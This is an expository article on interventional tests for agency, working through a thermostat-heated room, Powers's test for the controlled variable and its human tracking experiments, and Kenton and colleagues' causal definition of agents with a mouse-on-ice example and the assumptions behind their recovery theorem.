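# Testing for agency by intervention: the test for the controlled variable, causal definitions of agents, and measures of goal-directedness

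## Feedback loops, causal models and the ways an environment can change

An interventional test for agency is an experiment to find out whether a system pursues a goal. The experimenter changes something in the system's surroundings, or the link between its actions and their results, and records how the system responds. The system may be a thermostat, an animal, a company or a trained neural network. Psychologists, control engineers and computer scientists have all proposed such tests, but they do not all mean the same thing by a goal.

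Watching a system without interfering is rarely enough to tell whether it has a goal. In *The Study of Living Control Systems*, the psychologist Marken retells William James's 1890 example, in which iron filings moving towards a magnet look much like Romeo moving towards Juliet until something blocks the way. The filings stop against a card placed in front of the magnet, but Romeo finds a way past a wall.

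An experimenter can change other things besides adding an obstacle. In the disturbance test, which comes from control theory, the experimenter pushes on a quantity and checks whether the system's actions cancel the push. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) instead proposes changing the effects of the system's actions and checking whether its rule for acting changes too. Other researchers score how well a supposed goal predicts behaviour, or how reliably an outcome occurs despite perturbations. A room with a heater and a thermostat is a useful example for comparing these criteria because it is small enough to solve by hand.

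### A heated room

Let T be the indoor temperature in degrees Celsius, d the outdoor temperature and h the heater's output. The room obeys

T = kh + d,

where k is the heater's effect: the number of degrees by which one unit of heat raises the room above the outdoors. The thermostat sets the heat in proportion to how far the room falls short of its setting r:

h = G(r − T).

Take r = 20, G = 9, k = 1 and an outdoor temperature of 10. Temperature now depends on heat and heat on temperature. Both equations hold at once, so, as Marken stresses, one has to solve them together. Putting the second into the first gives T = kG(r − T) + d, and collecting the terms in T gives

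T = (kGr + d)/(1 + kG) = (180 + 10)/10 = 19.

The heater puts out 9 units, which hold the room nine degrees above the outdoors. The room stays one degree short of 20 because this thermostat makes heat only in proportion to the shortfall, and at exactly 20 degrees it would make none.

T is the *controlled variable*, a quantity that a system senses and keeps near a *reference value* (here r) by acting against whatever would move it. The outdoor temperature is a *disturbance*, an outside influence that would move T if the thermostat did nothing. The *feedback function* is the rule by which the system's output affects the variable it senses; in this room it is multiplication by k. *Control blindness* (Willett, Marken and colleagues, 2017) describes the same parts in the example of a person taking a shower, who turns the handle to keep the water comfortable while other people in the building draw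 off hot water. *When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2015) does not count a nail as a control system, even though a nail also keeps things in place, because a control system draws on a source of energy to hold its variable in place.

The product kG is the *loop gain*. Follow a shortfall of one degree once round the loop: it calls up G units of heat, and these supply kG degrees of warming. The solution above can also take the form

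T = r − (r − d)/(1 + kG),

which makes the role of the gain easier to see. Without heating, the room would sit ten degrees below the setting; with a loop gain of 9, the gap shrinks to a tenth of that. The same factor applies to changes in the weather, so one degree colder outside means a tenth of a degree colder inside. Lecture notes from KTH, the technical university in Stockholm, give this as the general result: closing the loop multiplies the effect of a disturbance by 1/(1 + loop gain). As the gain grows, T approaches r and the heat output approaches (r − d)/k, a quantity that depends on the weather, the setting and the heater, and no longer on G.

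This algebra assumes that the room's temperature settles. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, calls the approach quasi-static and compares it to the way physicists treat a lever, as if both ends moved at the same instant. The approximation holds as long as transients die out quickly. Suppose that each minute the temperature moves one twentieth of the way from its present value to kh + d, the level that the current heat would eventually sustain. Starting at 10 degrees, it rises to 14.5, 16.75 and then about 17.9, and the remaining distance to 19 halves every minute.

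*Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) shows that, in general, a feedback system can have a solution without settling at it. The room's equations have exactly one solution whenever 1 + kG is not zero. But if the room responded fully to the thermostat in a single step, its temperature would never reach that solution, even though the equations would be the same. From 10 degrees, the thermostat would call for 90 units of heat, the room would jump to 100 degrees, and the thermostat would then call for 720 units of cooling. This is why, in Marken's account, a system with a high loop gain has to respond slowly.

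### The same room as a causal model

A *structural causal model* is a list of variables, with an equation for each that gives its value in terms of its direct causes. In the usual definition, given in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023), *endogenous* variables are determined inside the model by functions of their causes, while *exogenous* variables stand for everything the model leaves unexplained and are the source of all its randomness. The equations have a direction. T = kh + d and h = (T − d)/k are equivalent as algebra, but as causal claims the first means that the heater's output h affects the room's temperature T, and the second means that the temperature affects the heater's output.

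For the heated room, d, h and T are endogenous, and an exogenous variable for the weather determines d. Drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect gives d → T, h → T and T → h, and the last two arrows form a cycle. Many causal methods don't allow cycles, and Kenton and colleagues also exclude them among ordinary variables such as these. The standard solution is to use a separate variable for each quantity at each time, which removes the cycle. The temperature at 8:00 determines the heat at 8:00, and these two, together with the weather, determine the temperature at 8:01.

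An *intervention* replaces one or more of the equations and leaves the others unchanged. A *hard* intervention sets a variable to a constant. If someone overrides the thermostat and sets the heater to 5 units, written do(h = 5), this setting replaces the thermostat's equation and T = 5 + 10 = 15. *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models* (2013) does the same for systems that settle to an equilibrium, replacing the equation that held the variable in balance with one that sets it to the chosen value. A *soft* intervention substitutes a different equation, which may still depend on the variable's causes. Turning G down from 9 to 4 is soft because the heat still depends on the temperature, but more weakly. The room then settles at 18.

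Control loops show why the difference between intervening and observing matters. Suppose somebody logs the room all winter without touching the thermostat. The equations give T = 18 + 0.1d and h = 18 − 0.9d, so the coldest days have both the most heat and the lowest indoor temperature. Plotted against heat, temperature falls by a ninth of a degree for each extra unit. The points follow the thermostat's rule solved for temperature, T = 20 − h/9, but a reader could mistake the slope for the heater's effect and conclude that the heater cools the room. Setting the heat by hand to several values on days with the same weather recovers the true effect, one degree per unit. Ni derives the general result that an ordinary regression in a feedback loop mixes up the two directions of influence, while fixing one variable breaks the return path and isolates that variable's effect on the other.

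Sometimes the correlations vanish. Kennaway simulated a controller whose output keeps changing as long as any error remains, and ran it for 1,000 simulated seconds under a slowly varying random disturbance. The output and the controlled variable act directly on each other, but the correlation between them was 0.002. The correlation between the output and the disturbance was −0.999, even though the disturbance can affect the output only through the controlled variable. Collecting more data of the same kind would not have helped to identify these causal links.

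### Values, mechanisms and policies

A system's *policy* is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. The thermostat's policy is h = 9(20 − T). Hammond and colleagues' definition also allows for chance. In it, a decision rule gives the probability of each action in each situation the agent can observe, and a policy is the set of rules for all of the agent's decisions.

A policy, like some other parts of the system, normally stays the same from one day to the next. A guest who sets the heater to 5 units for an evening changes one value, and the thermostat's rule applies again the next morning. A landlord who fits a different heater changes k, and so changes the relation between heat and temperature on every later day. The temperature, the heat and the weather on a particular occasion are *object-level variables*. A *mechanism variable* describes how an object-level variable depends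 on its causes. For T the mechanism is k, and for h it is the policy, that is, the values of G and r. The mechanism for the weather is the distribution of outdoor temperatures that the local climate produces, so a cold night changes a value, while a move to Norway changes the mechanism. Diagrams that show both kinds of variable, with arrows between mechanisms, are called mechanised causal graphs.

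Kenton and colleagues illustrate the distinction by imagining the same situation repeated many times. A change of mechanism applies in every round, so a system that learns from earlier rounds can adapt to it. The policy can't take account of a change of value, because that change occurs in a single round after learning has ended.

The timing of a change therefore matters as much as the change itself. Suppose an installer picks G for each new room and aims for a loop gain of 9. If she knows that the heater has only half the usual effect, she sets G to 18, and the room settles at 19 degrees as before. If somebody swaps in the weaker heater after she has left, G is still 9 and the room settles at about 18.2. The two rooms have identical heaters and weather, but only in the first could the process that chose the policy respond to the weaker heater.

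Hammond and colleagues call these *pre-policy* and *post-policy* interventions. To work out the effect of a pre-policy intervention, one changes the situation and then solves for the policies. For a post-policy intervention, the order is reversed. Their running example is a job market in which a firm's automated hiring system can see whether applicants went to university but not whether they are hard-working. Suppose the system has settled on hiring all graduates and no one else. If a lottery then decides who may go to university, applicants who lose it aren't hired. If the firm instead learns of the lottery before choosing its rule, it can infer nothing about an applicant from a degree. Its best rule is then to hire everyone, given the example's payoffs and that half the applicants are hard-working.

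In the formalism, a pre-policy intervention acts on a mechanism variable, and a post-policy intervention acts on an object-level variable. Installing a new heater after the policy is chosen is modelled as a soft intervention on T, which changes the equation for temperature but not the thermostat's policy, even though a new heater sounds like a change of mechanism. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, point out that earlier work made every intervention visible either to all the agents or to none, and they extend the theory to the cases in between, where only some agents can see the intervention. For example, an installer may know about the heater when the tenant who chooses r does not.

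### Three changes to the room

We can compare the criteria using three changes to the environment. In *colder weather*, the outdoor temperature d falls from 10 to 0. With a *weaker heater*, k drops from 1 to 0.5. With a *reversed heater*, k becomes −1, so each unit of output cools the room by one degree, as if the thermostat were wired to an air conditioner instead. The thermostat's rule is h = 9(20 − T) in every row below.

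| Change | The room's equation | Loop gain kG | Solution of the two equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | T = h + 10 | 9 | T = 19, h = 9 |
| Colder weather | T = h + 0 | 9 | T = 18, h = 18 |
| Weaker heater | T = 0.5h + 10 | 4.5 | T ≈ 18.2, h ≈ 16.4 |
| Reversed heater | T = −h + 10 | −9 | T = 21.25, h = −11.25 (the room does not settle there) |

Colder weather alters the disturbance and leaves the feedback function alone. The weaker and the reversed heater do the opposite.

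The earlier warning about settling applies to the last row. With a loop gain of −9, the equations still have exactly one solution, but if the temperature differs from it at all, the difference grows. If the heater reverses while the room is at 19 degrees, and the room again covers a twentieth of the distance each minute, the temperature falls to 18.1, then 16.8, then 15.1. As the room gets colder, the thermostat raises the output, which cools the room further, until the machine reaches its maximum power.

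The change in each row can also come either before or after somebody has fixed the thermostat's rule. The proposed criteria for agency differ over which of these changes an experimenter should make and what response would count as evidence of a goal. On which systems do they still give the same result, and what explains the difference where they don't? Which of them can anyone apply in practice to a large neural network, which has no labelled k, d or r?

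## The test for the controlled variable

The disturbance test needs only the first of these changes, colder weather. William T. Powers developed it as part of perceptual control theory, which explains behaviour as action that keeps an organism's perceptions near reference values. He, Clark and McFarland published a first set of demonstrations in 1960, according to Closed Loop's *Portable PCT Demonstrations* (1993), and Powers added others in a 1973 book. His 1978 article included a statistical version of the test. In *The Nature of Robots*, written for the home-computer magazine BYTE, Powers (1979) set out the steps, gave readers a program for trying the test and called it "the nearest approach I know of to mind reading".

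A variable under good control hardly moves, so there is little to see. The experimenter has to work out what should have happened and notice that it didn't. The procedure goes roughly like this:

1. Choose a variable that the system might be controlling. It has to be something that can vary. Nobody can control a car as such, Powers points out, only its speed, its direction, its dirtiness and so on.
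2. Predict how far a disturbance would move the variable if nothing acted against it. Without a prediction, a variable that the system defends looks the same as one that the disturbance could never have moved.
3. Apply disturbances of various sizes and in both directions. Some unrelated change might happen to cancel one push, but it would hardly cancel them all.
4. Compare the actual effect with the predicted one. If they are about the same, the system does not control this variable.
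5. If the actual effect is much smaller, find what opposed the disturbance and check that it varies with the disturbance. This catches mistaken predictions, for example when the disturbance never reached the variable.
6. Find out how the system senses the variable, and block that path. The disturbance should now have its full effect. If the opposition continues, either this was the wrong sensor or the system is responding to something else. Blocking the action from step 5 should end the control too. If it doesn't, that action wasn't what held the variable in place.
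7. After a failure at any step, revise the hypothesis and start again.

Powers's own list has nine steps. It doesn't mention blocking the action, but it does require the experimenter to find a sensor before concluding that there is a control system.

His illustration is a statue that barely tilts when someone pushes it. The experimenter might find an iron rod bracing its back, in which case the prediction was wrong. Or the experimenter might find that motors wired to a black box tilt the base against every push. Covering a nearby photocell to test whether it is the sensor only turns on the floodlights, and the statue still resists. Disconnecting four strain gauges in the base lets it tilt. The box controls where the statue's weight presses on the base, which the gauges measure. The visible tilt, which a human observer would naturally pick at step 1, is only a related variable.

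### The test in the heated room

Suppose the experimenter hypothesizes that the thermostat controls the indoor temperature T. The outdoor temperature then falls from 10 degrees to 0. If the heat output stayed at 9 units, the room would also cool by ten degrees, from 19 to 9. It cools by only one degree, to 18. The opposing action is easy to find, because the heater's output has risen from 9 units to 18, which makes up the other nine degrees.

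The experimenter can block the sensing by putting the thermostat's sensor in a box that stays at 19 degrees. The thermostat then keeps the heater at 9 units whatever happens in the room, and the same cold weather cools the room to 9 degrees. Locking the heater at 9 units has the same effect, so the hypothesis passes.

The test would have ruled out a different guess, that the thermostat controls how much warmer the room is than the outdoors. If the heat were fixed, that difference would stay at 9 degrees in any weather. It actually doubles to 18, so the thermostat is not holding it constant.

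The sensing step also rules out a heating system that reads only an outdoor thermometer, which compensates for the weather but doesn't control the room's temperature. If its rule is h = 20 − d, its output rises from 10 units to 20 when the cold arrives, and the room stays at exactly 20 degrees, so it does better than the thermostat on the comparison in step 4. But it has no indoor sensor to block, and if somebody opens a window, the room cools by the full amount because the outdoor thermometer can't detect the open window.

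### Finding out what people control

In one of the 1978 experiments, Powers showed people four cursors side by side on a screen. Each cursor drifted up and down under its own random disturbance. A single handle moved all four by equal amounts, but it moved the first and third in the opposite direction to the second and fourth. Each person chose one cursor and held it still. To identify the chosen cursor from the data, Powers calculated a stability factor,

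S = 1 − √(V_exp / V_obs),

where V_obs is the variance of the cursor's position and V_exp is the variance it would have had if the handle and the disturbance had moved independently. A value of 0 means no control, and −4 means that the cursor moved a fifth as much as expected. Chosen cursors typically scored between −4 and −9. The others scored between +1 and −1 in short runs and close to 0 over ten minutes. For the thermostat, S is about −12: each degree of weather changes the heat by 0.9 units, and the two effects almost cancel.

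Covering the chosen cursor with a strip of cardboard ended the control. Covering any of the others made no difference.

People could also control less obvious variables with the same handle. They could keep the first and fourth cursors level with each other, or hold three cursors in a straight line. Powers counted 16 variables that a person could control, including the four single positions. The test can only find the ones the experimenter thinks of. When someone keeps two cursors level, both still wander up and down together. If their disturbances are independent and equally large, each position, tested on its own, scores about −0.7, which is within the range for uncontrolled cursors in short runs.

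Marken used a similar method in 1982 to find out which of two lines on a screen a person intended to move. The computer pushed both lines about at random, and the arrow keys moved both, at different rates. Two people each did ten one-minute trials. They wrote down their chosen line beforehand and then moved it back and forth in any pattern they liked. If nobody touches the keys, a line follows its disturbance. In all 20 trials, the chosen line's position correlated less with the disturbance than the other line's did. For the chosen and unchosen lines, the correlations averaged −0.05 and 0.36 for one person and 0.09 and 0.34 for the second, though in one trial they were as close as 0.25 and 0.28. MindReadings' *The Test for the Controlled Variable*, on Marken's website, runs a live version with three moving characters. A visitor moves one on purpose, and the computer identifies which one,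 though an onlooker can't tell by watching.

Willett and colleagues measured how badly people do when they only watch. They filmed two people drawing on a whiteboard with pens that pulled on opposite ends of a pair of knotted rubber bands. The demonstrator moved his pen about, and the volunteer was told to keep the knot over a dot. Runkel (2003) describes in *Do it yourself* how, with identical bands, the volunteer's hand has to mirror every movement of the demonstrator's.

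Viewers of the 32-second video had to guess what the volunteer had been told to do. In the first study, none of the 102 participants got it right. They suggested that he was copying the other person, doing the opposite, or drawing something, such as a horse, a map of Crete or two kangaroos boxing. In an online version, 26 of the 203 people who hadn't seen the demonstration before (13%) answered correctly. A third study asked some participants to watch the knot and others to watch the volunteer's pen. Five of the 40 knot-watchers and four of the 39 pen-watchers answered correctly, so watching the knot didn't help much. When told the answer, most people in the first two studies found it very believable.

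To check that the volunteer was controlling the knot, the researchers built a computer model with two control loops, one for the knot's horizontal position and one for its vertical position. Given the demonstrator's movements, the model produced pen movements that correlated 0.98 with the volunteer's and differed from them by about 3% of their range. The model fit best when its reference position was slightly away from the dot. The researchers attribute this to the volunteer seeing the board at an angle, which made the knot look centred when it wasn't.

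The model shows that a system whose only goal is the position of the knot would draw this picture. It doesn't rule out the mirroring hypothesis, because someone trying to mirror the demonstrator would have drawn nearly the same thing. In this study, the researchers could tell which goal the volunteer had because they knew the instructions. Without them, an experimenter would need another disturbance, such as a third rubber band pulling on the knot. A volunteer controlling the knot would oppose the new pull, and one mirroring the demonstrator's hand would not.

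Sometimes a person can't oppose the disturbance that would distinguish two hypotheses about what they are controlling. Marken faced this problem in a task where people used a mouse to keep a cursor level with a target moving up and down beside it. They might have been controlling the vertical distance between cursor and target, or the angle of the line joining them. Widening the horizontal gap changes the angle for a given vertical distance, but people couldn't use the mouse to narrow the gap again. Marken therefore simulated one controller for distance and another for angle, ran both on the same target movements, and compared which performed more like the people.

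Two participants did ten one-minute trials, one with an easy disturbance and one with a difficult disturbance at each of five gaps from 0 to 980 pixels. They tracked less well as the gap widened. The angle model also tracked less well, because a given error makes a smaller angle at wide gaps, which lowers the loop gain. The distance model tracked about equally well at every gap. Averaged over the two participants, the angle model accounted for 99% of the variance in performance across gaps and the distance model for 51%.

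Marken also tested whether people control distance but see it less clearly across a wide gap. He made the distance model respond only to errors above a threshold, which rose with the gap. With four fitted thresholds, this model matched the participants' overall performance as well as an angle model with one fitted noise level did. The angle model still matched both participants' detailed cursor movements more closely. This is good evidence against the distance models Marken tried, but weaker evidence against distance control in general, because he tested only two people and one way their vision might be limited.

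### Where the test can go wrong

Some things stay in place without controlling anything. SERC's *Equilibrium, Stability, Behavior Over Time, Linear Process, and Time Delays* (2006), a teaching page hosted by Carleton College, gives the standard example of a ball at the bottom of a bowl, which tends to return there after a small push. Under a steady sideways push, the ball moves less far than it would on a table. An experimenter who predicted that it would move as far as on a table would wrongly pass the ball at step 4.

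Step 2 should prevent this mistake, because a correct prediction includes the slope of the bowl. The ball then goes exactly as far as predicted, and the test stops. But the experimenter might not know about the bowl, just as the visitor to the statue didn't know about the iron rod. In that case, the experimenter will probably discover the bowl when looking for the opposing force at step 5. The ball could still pass that step, because the force from the bowl varies systematically with the push, but it fails at step 6 because there is no sensor to block.

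A cellar cut into warm rock shows how much depends on the sensing step. Suppose the rock stays at 20 degrees and exchanges heat with the cellar nine times as readily as the outdoor air does. The temperature settles where heat flows in from the rock as fast as it escapes to the air:

9(20 − T) = T − d, so T = (180 + d)/10.

This formula is the same as the thermostat's. When the outdoor temperature falls from 10 to 0 degrees, the cellar cools from 19 degrees to 18, and the heat from the rock rises from 9 units to 18. An observer could not distinguish the cellar from the heated room using any record of settled temperatures and heat flows in different weather. Requiring a source of energy, as Kennaway does to exclude nails, does not exclude the cellar, because the rock supplies heat.

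Unlike the rock, the thermostat has a separate part that registers the temperature, so the experimenter can enclose this sensor and leave the heater working. This is why Powers refuses to count anything without a sensor as a control system, and that requirement is a good answer to the example of the ball in the bowl. But an experimenter who can't find or block the sensor can't complete the test, however strongly something opposes the disturbances.

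Weak control is also hard to detect. With a loop gain of 9, the thermostat lets through a tenth of the effect of a change in the weather. With a gain of 1 it would let through half, and with a gain of 0.1 the room would cool by 9.1 degrees instead of 10, a difference that someone with a poor thermometer could easily miss. Powers says only that the effect should be "markedly smaller" than predicted, and there is no natural threshold. Marken, in *Control of Size*, concedes that it is hard to tell what people are controlling when they control it badly. His answer is to compare several definitions of the variable and keep the one with the highest stability score. That makes control a matter of degree, which seems right for a thermostat with an adjustable gain. The people in Powers's tracking tasks were clearly controlling, with an estimated loop gain that was usually at least 30, enough to cancel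 about 97% of a disturbance.

Even a strong controller can fail the test if it is already at its maximum output. Suppose the heater reaches its maximum of 18 units when the outdoor temperature is 0. If the outdoor temperature then falls to −10, the room cools from 18 degrees to 8. An experimenter who began the test at 0 degrees would see the full ten-degree effect and conclude that nothing was controlling the temperature. Powers allows for this by expecting opposition only "within some limits" and by varying the size and direction of the disturbances. Raising the outdoor temperature from 0 to 10 would reveal the thermostat, because the room would warm by only one degree.

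Measuring too early can hide the thermostat's control or make it seem to have acted before it has. The room from earlier moves a twentieth of the way towards its eventual temperature each minute. After one minute of the cold weather it has cooled from 19 degrees to 18.5. It would also have reached 18.5 with the heat fixed, because the thermostat has only just begun to respond. An experimenter who stops there and has correctly predicted the first minute with fixed heat finds no control. An experimenter who wrongly predicted an immediate fall of ten degrees sees a fall of half a degree and attributes the difference to the thermostat. After an hour the thermostat's effect is clear, because its room is at 18 degrees and a room with fixed heat would be at about 9.5.

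A continuously changing disturbance must be slow enough for the system to keep up. Flach explains in *Control with an Eye for Perception* that every physical system responds with some delay, so a good controller has a high gain for slow changes and a low gain for fast ones. If its gain were high for fast changes too, its corrections would arrive too late and make the errors grow. The system therefore does little to oppose disturbances above the frequency at which the loop gain drops to 1. Powers limited his disturbances to about one swing every five seconds. In *Detection of Intention*, Marken likewise recommends smooth, slow disturbances for finding out which of several cars on a screen is following another on purpose.

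A reference value that changes during the test is harder to deal with. If a tenant turns the thermostat down from 20 degrees to 10 just as the outdoor temperature falls from 10 to 0, the room cools from 19 degrees to 9 and the heater stays at 9 units, exactly as if there were no thermostat. Powers regards the ability to change reference values as one of the most important properties of people, so he can't treat such changes as rare accidents.

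In his experiments he first recorded the person's behavior without the disturbance. He also asked people to move a cursor in a slow, regular rhythm. When he turned on the disturbance, the cursor kept its rhythm while the handle movements became irregular. The controlled variable was the pattern, and a test for a constant position would have missed it. This reply works when the experimenter can record the pattern in advance or specify it in some other way. Otherwise a theorist could explain away any failed test by supposing that the reference value had moved. In the case of the heated room, the experimenter can repeat the test on many days when the weather is unrelated to the tenant's habits. The changes in the setting then average out, and the thermostat's opposition to the weather remains.

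### What a pass establishes

Passing the whole test shows only that a system controls this variable against disturbances like the ones in the test, with its present feedback function. In MindReadings' *Just Following Instructions*, a person keeps a disk on a screen at a constant size and does it well until the disks around it begin to grow and shrink. In Marken's example, control of the disk's size then becomes nearly three times worse, because the person was controlling its size relative to the others. While the surrounding disks stayed constant, the test could not have distinguished control of the disk's size from control of its relative size.

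The feedback function is half of the loop, so changing it can change how well the system controls the variable. With the weaker heater, the same thermostat lets the same cold weather lower the room temperature by 1.8 degrees instead of one, and with the reversed heater it doesn't control the temperature at all. People can be less sensitive to such changes. Powers made the relation between the handle and the cursor curved, so that a small hand movement had three times as much effect at the edge of the screen as at the centre. Practised subjects held the cursor as steadily as before, to within about 2% of its range, and most noticed no difference.

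Their hand movements did change, in a way that Powers could calculate from the curve alone. To keep the cursor still, a person must always move their hand to where it cancels the disturbance. A graph of hand position against disturbance therefore shows how the handle works, but very little about the person holding it. Powers calls this the behavioural illusion. He thinks psychologists have often mistaken disturbances for stimuli that cause behaviour, and features of the environment for laws about the organism.

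Powers applies the same reasoning to animals that press a lever for food. Suppose an animal gets one pellet for every ten presses and keeps its supply at three pellets a minute, which takes 30 presses a minute. If an experimenter adds a disturbance of one free pellet a minute, the pressing should drop to 20 a minute, and with three free pellets it should stop. If the experimenter instead changes the feedback function by requiring 20 presses per pellet, the animal should press 60 times a minute. Powers reports that animals do stop pressing when they get enough free food, and that they press faster when each pellet takes more presses. On his account, the animal doesn't have to learn a new rule in either case, because a single fixed rule, pressing harder the further the food supply falls below its reference value, produces all of these rates.

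## Agents as systems whose policies respond to changed mechanisms

On Powers's account, an animal that presses twice as fast when each pellet takes twice as many presses is still following the same rule. Another test for agency is whether the rule itself can change. Kenton and colleagues define agents, roughly, as systems that would adopt a different policy if their actions had different effects. In the corresponding *mechanism-change test*, the experimenter changes how a system's actions affect the world, in a way the system can learn about, and checks whether its policy changes.

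Kenton and colleagues contrast a firm with a rock. The firm sets its price to maximise profit, and it would probably charge something different if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe, so it stops the water as well as a purpose-made plug would, but it would not have been bigger if the pipe had been wider. Someone who looked only at how well each blocks the pipe could not tell the rock from the plug.

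### Reasons and feedback

The definition draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett. He used the term *intentional stance* for predicting a system's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it, and he thought people were justified in taking this stance whenever it helped them predict. Kenton and colleagues take from him the idea that agents act for reasons. If the firm charges ten pounds because it expects that price to bring in the most money, then a different expectation should lead to a different price, which an experimenter can check.

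The criterion is also stricter than usefulness alone, because it can be useful to think of a thermostat as wanting the room at 20 degrees even if nothing would make the thermostat change its rule. Kenton and colleagues say their definition could be an alternative to the intentional stance or an elaboration of it, depending on how one interprets Dennett.

They say the same about cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, in which an agent is a system whose behaviour adapts to achieve an objective. The heated room shows how the two definitions can differ. When the weather turns colder, the thermostat doubles its output from 9 units to 18, so its behaviour adapts. But its policy is h = 9(20 − T) both before and after, and only a change in that formula would count under the causal definition.

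### A mouse on ice

In Kenton and colleagues' main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares in a row. The mouse chooses to go left or right (D), ends up in one of the outer squares (X), and either finds cheese there or doesn't (U). The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite one. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left.

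A mouse that chooses right can get the cheese in two ways. It can arrive on the right when the cheese is there, or it can slip to the left when the cheese happens to be on the left. The total probability is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7.

Choosing left gives it the cheese with probability 0.3. The advantage of choosing right is the difference between the two probabilities, which simplifies to (2p − 1)(2q − 1). Right is therefore better when p and q are both above or both below one half, and left is better when one is above and the other below.

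| p | q | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | If it chooses left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | right |
| 0.75 or 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | no difference |
| 0.5 | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | no difference |

Moving most of the cheese to the left makes left the best choice, and so does making the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose. Doing both makes right the best choice again. Many smaller changes don't change the best choice. If p falls from 0.75 to 0.6, choosing right still gives the mouse a 58% chance of cheese, so even a perfectly rational mouse would still choose right. An experimenter who tried only this change would wrongly conclude that the mouse doesn't adapt.

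Kenton and colleagues represent these experiments with a *mechanised structural causal model*, which gives each of the object-level variables D, X and U exactly one mechanism variable. The mechanism for the position X is p, for the cheese U it is q, and for the decision D it is the mouse's policy. The arrows between mechanism variables, unlike those between object-level variables, can form a cycle, which is useful when two players each adapt to the other's policy.

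The mouse's graph has the object-level arrows D → X → U and an arrow from each mechanism to its own variable. It also has arrows from p and q to the policy, because changing either number can change which way the mouse learns to go. No arrow runs from the policy to p or q, since the mouse's habits don't affect the ice or where the cheese is placed.

The arrows between mechanisms point the opposite way from those between events. The decision comes before the cheese, but the cheese mechanism influences the policy. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues describe this as a kind of backwards causality in *Agency from a causal perspective*. The influence still runs forward in time, because the mouse has learned from earlier rounds where the cheese tends to be, and that experience shapes its choice in this one.

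### Terminal edges

The mouse's policy responds to both mechanisms, but presumably the mouse cares about the cheese and not about which square it is standing in. To distinguish the two, Kenton and colleagues cut some of the causal links and check which responses remain. They do this with a *structural mechanism intervention*, which changes a variable's mechanism so that the variable no longer depends on its object-level causes. Setting p to 0.5 does this for the mouse's position, because the mouse then lands on either side at random, whatever it chose. Setting q to 0.5 does this for the cheese, because the mouse is then equally likely to find it on either side. Because these interventions change mechanisms, the mouse has a chance to learn of them.

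A link from the mechanism of one variable, W, to the mechanism of another, V, is a *terminal edge* if it meets two conditions:

1. V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism in at least some cases when W no longer affects anything downstream.
2. V's mechanism never responds to W's mechanism when V no longer affects anything downstream.

The edge from the cheese mechanism q to the policy is terminal because it meets both conditions. For condition 1, nothing in the model lies downstream of the cheese, so there is nothing to cut, and the mouse still responds to q. For condition 2, the experimenter cuts the decision off from its effects by setting p to 0.5. The last row of the table shows that the mouse then gets the cheese half the time, wherever the cheese usually is and whichever way the mouse goes, so it no longer has a reason to respond to q.

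The edge from the position mechanism p to the policy fails condition 1. Once the experimenter has set q to 0.5, the mouse's position doesn't affect whether it finds cheese, so the mouse has no reason to respond when the ice gets more slippery. It adapted to the ice before only because the ice affected its chances of getting the cheese.

Condition 2 excludes responses that don't depend on the effects of the action. For example, a mouse might turn towards the smell of cheese by reflex. Its choices would change with q even if it landed on a random side whichever way it turned, so the edge from q to its policy is not terminal.

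### From experiments to agents

So far we have known in advance that the mouse makes the decision and that cheese is its goal. Kenton and colleagues designed their algorithms to infer this from experiments, given only the list of variables and which of them are mechanisms.

The first step is *leave-one-out causal discovery*. To find out whether W directly affects V, the experimenter fixes every other variable by intervention and varies W. If the distribution of V changes, the algorithm draws an arrow from W to V. Because everything else is fixed, W can't be acting through another variable, and the method works even if the graph has cycles. The mouse's model has six variables, which gives 30 ordered pairs to check. Each pair may need checking at several settings of the other variables, because an effect can disappear at some settings. For example, p has no effect on the policy when q is 0.5.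 The number of experiments grows quickly in larger models.

Next, for each arrow from W's mechanism to V's, the experimenter cuts W off from its effects. If V's mechanism still responds to changes in W's, the algorithm labels the arrow as terminal. The experimenter then cuts V off from its effects instead, and if V's mechanism still responds, the algorithm removes the label.

The last step needs no further experiments. A variable whose mechanism has an incoming terminal edge is a decision, and one whose mechanism has an outgoing terminal edge is a *utility*, something an agent values for its own sake. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal edges belong to the same agent. All other variables are chance variables. The mouse's graph has one terminal edge, from q to the policy, so the algorithm identifies one agent, which chooses D for the sake of U. The algorithm identifies no agents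 in a system without terminal edges.

### What the theorem guarantees

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure is correct under five assumptions:

1. Each agent has at least one decision and one utility, and its decisions and utilities form a separate cluster. To find the clusters, one connects each decision to every utility of the same agent that it affects, unless it does so only through another of that agent's utilities. This rules out two agents with the same utility, and agents whose decisions don't affect their own utility.
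2. After any change of mechanism, every agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility in every situation, given what the other agents do.
3. When several policies are equally good, an agent always breaks the tie in the same way. It therefore never switches without a reason.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way, or, if it has no causes, set it to any constant.

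Their Theorem 1 guarantees that the algorithms recover the true structure of any system that satisfies all five conditions. They find the right arrows, correctly label every variable as a decision, a utility or neither, and assign each decision and utility to the right agent.

The mouse example illustrates the main idea of the proof. By assumption 5, the experimenter can remove the ice (p = 1) and always put the cheese on the right (q = 1). A mouse that satisfies assumption 2 will go right. If the experimenter then always puts the cheese on the left, the mouse will go left. In general, wherever a decision affects a utility, the experimenter can arrange for the agent's best choice to reverse when the utility's mechanism changes. If the experimenter then cuts the decision off from its effects, all policies are equally good, so by assumption 3 the agent doesn't switch. Both conditions for a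 terminal edge therefore hold.

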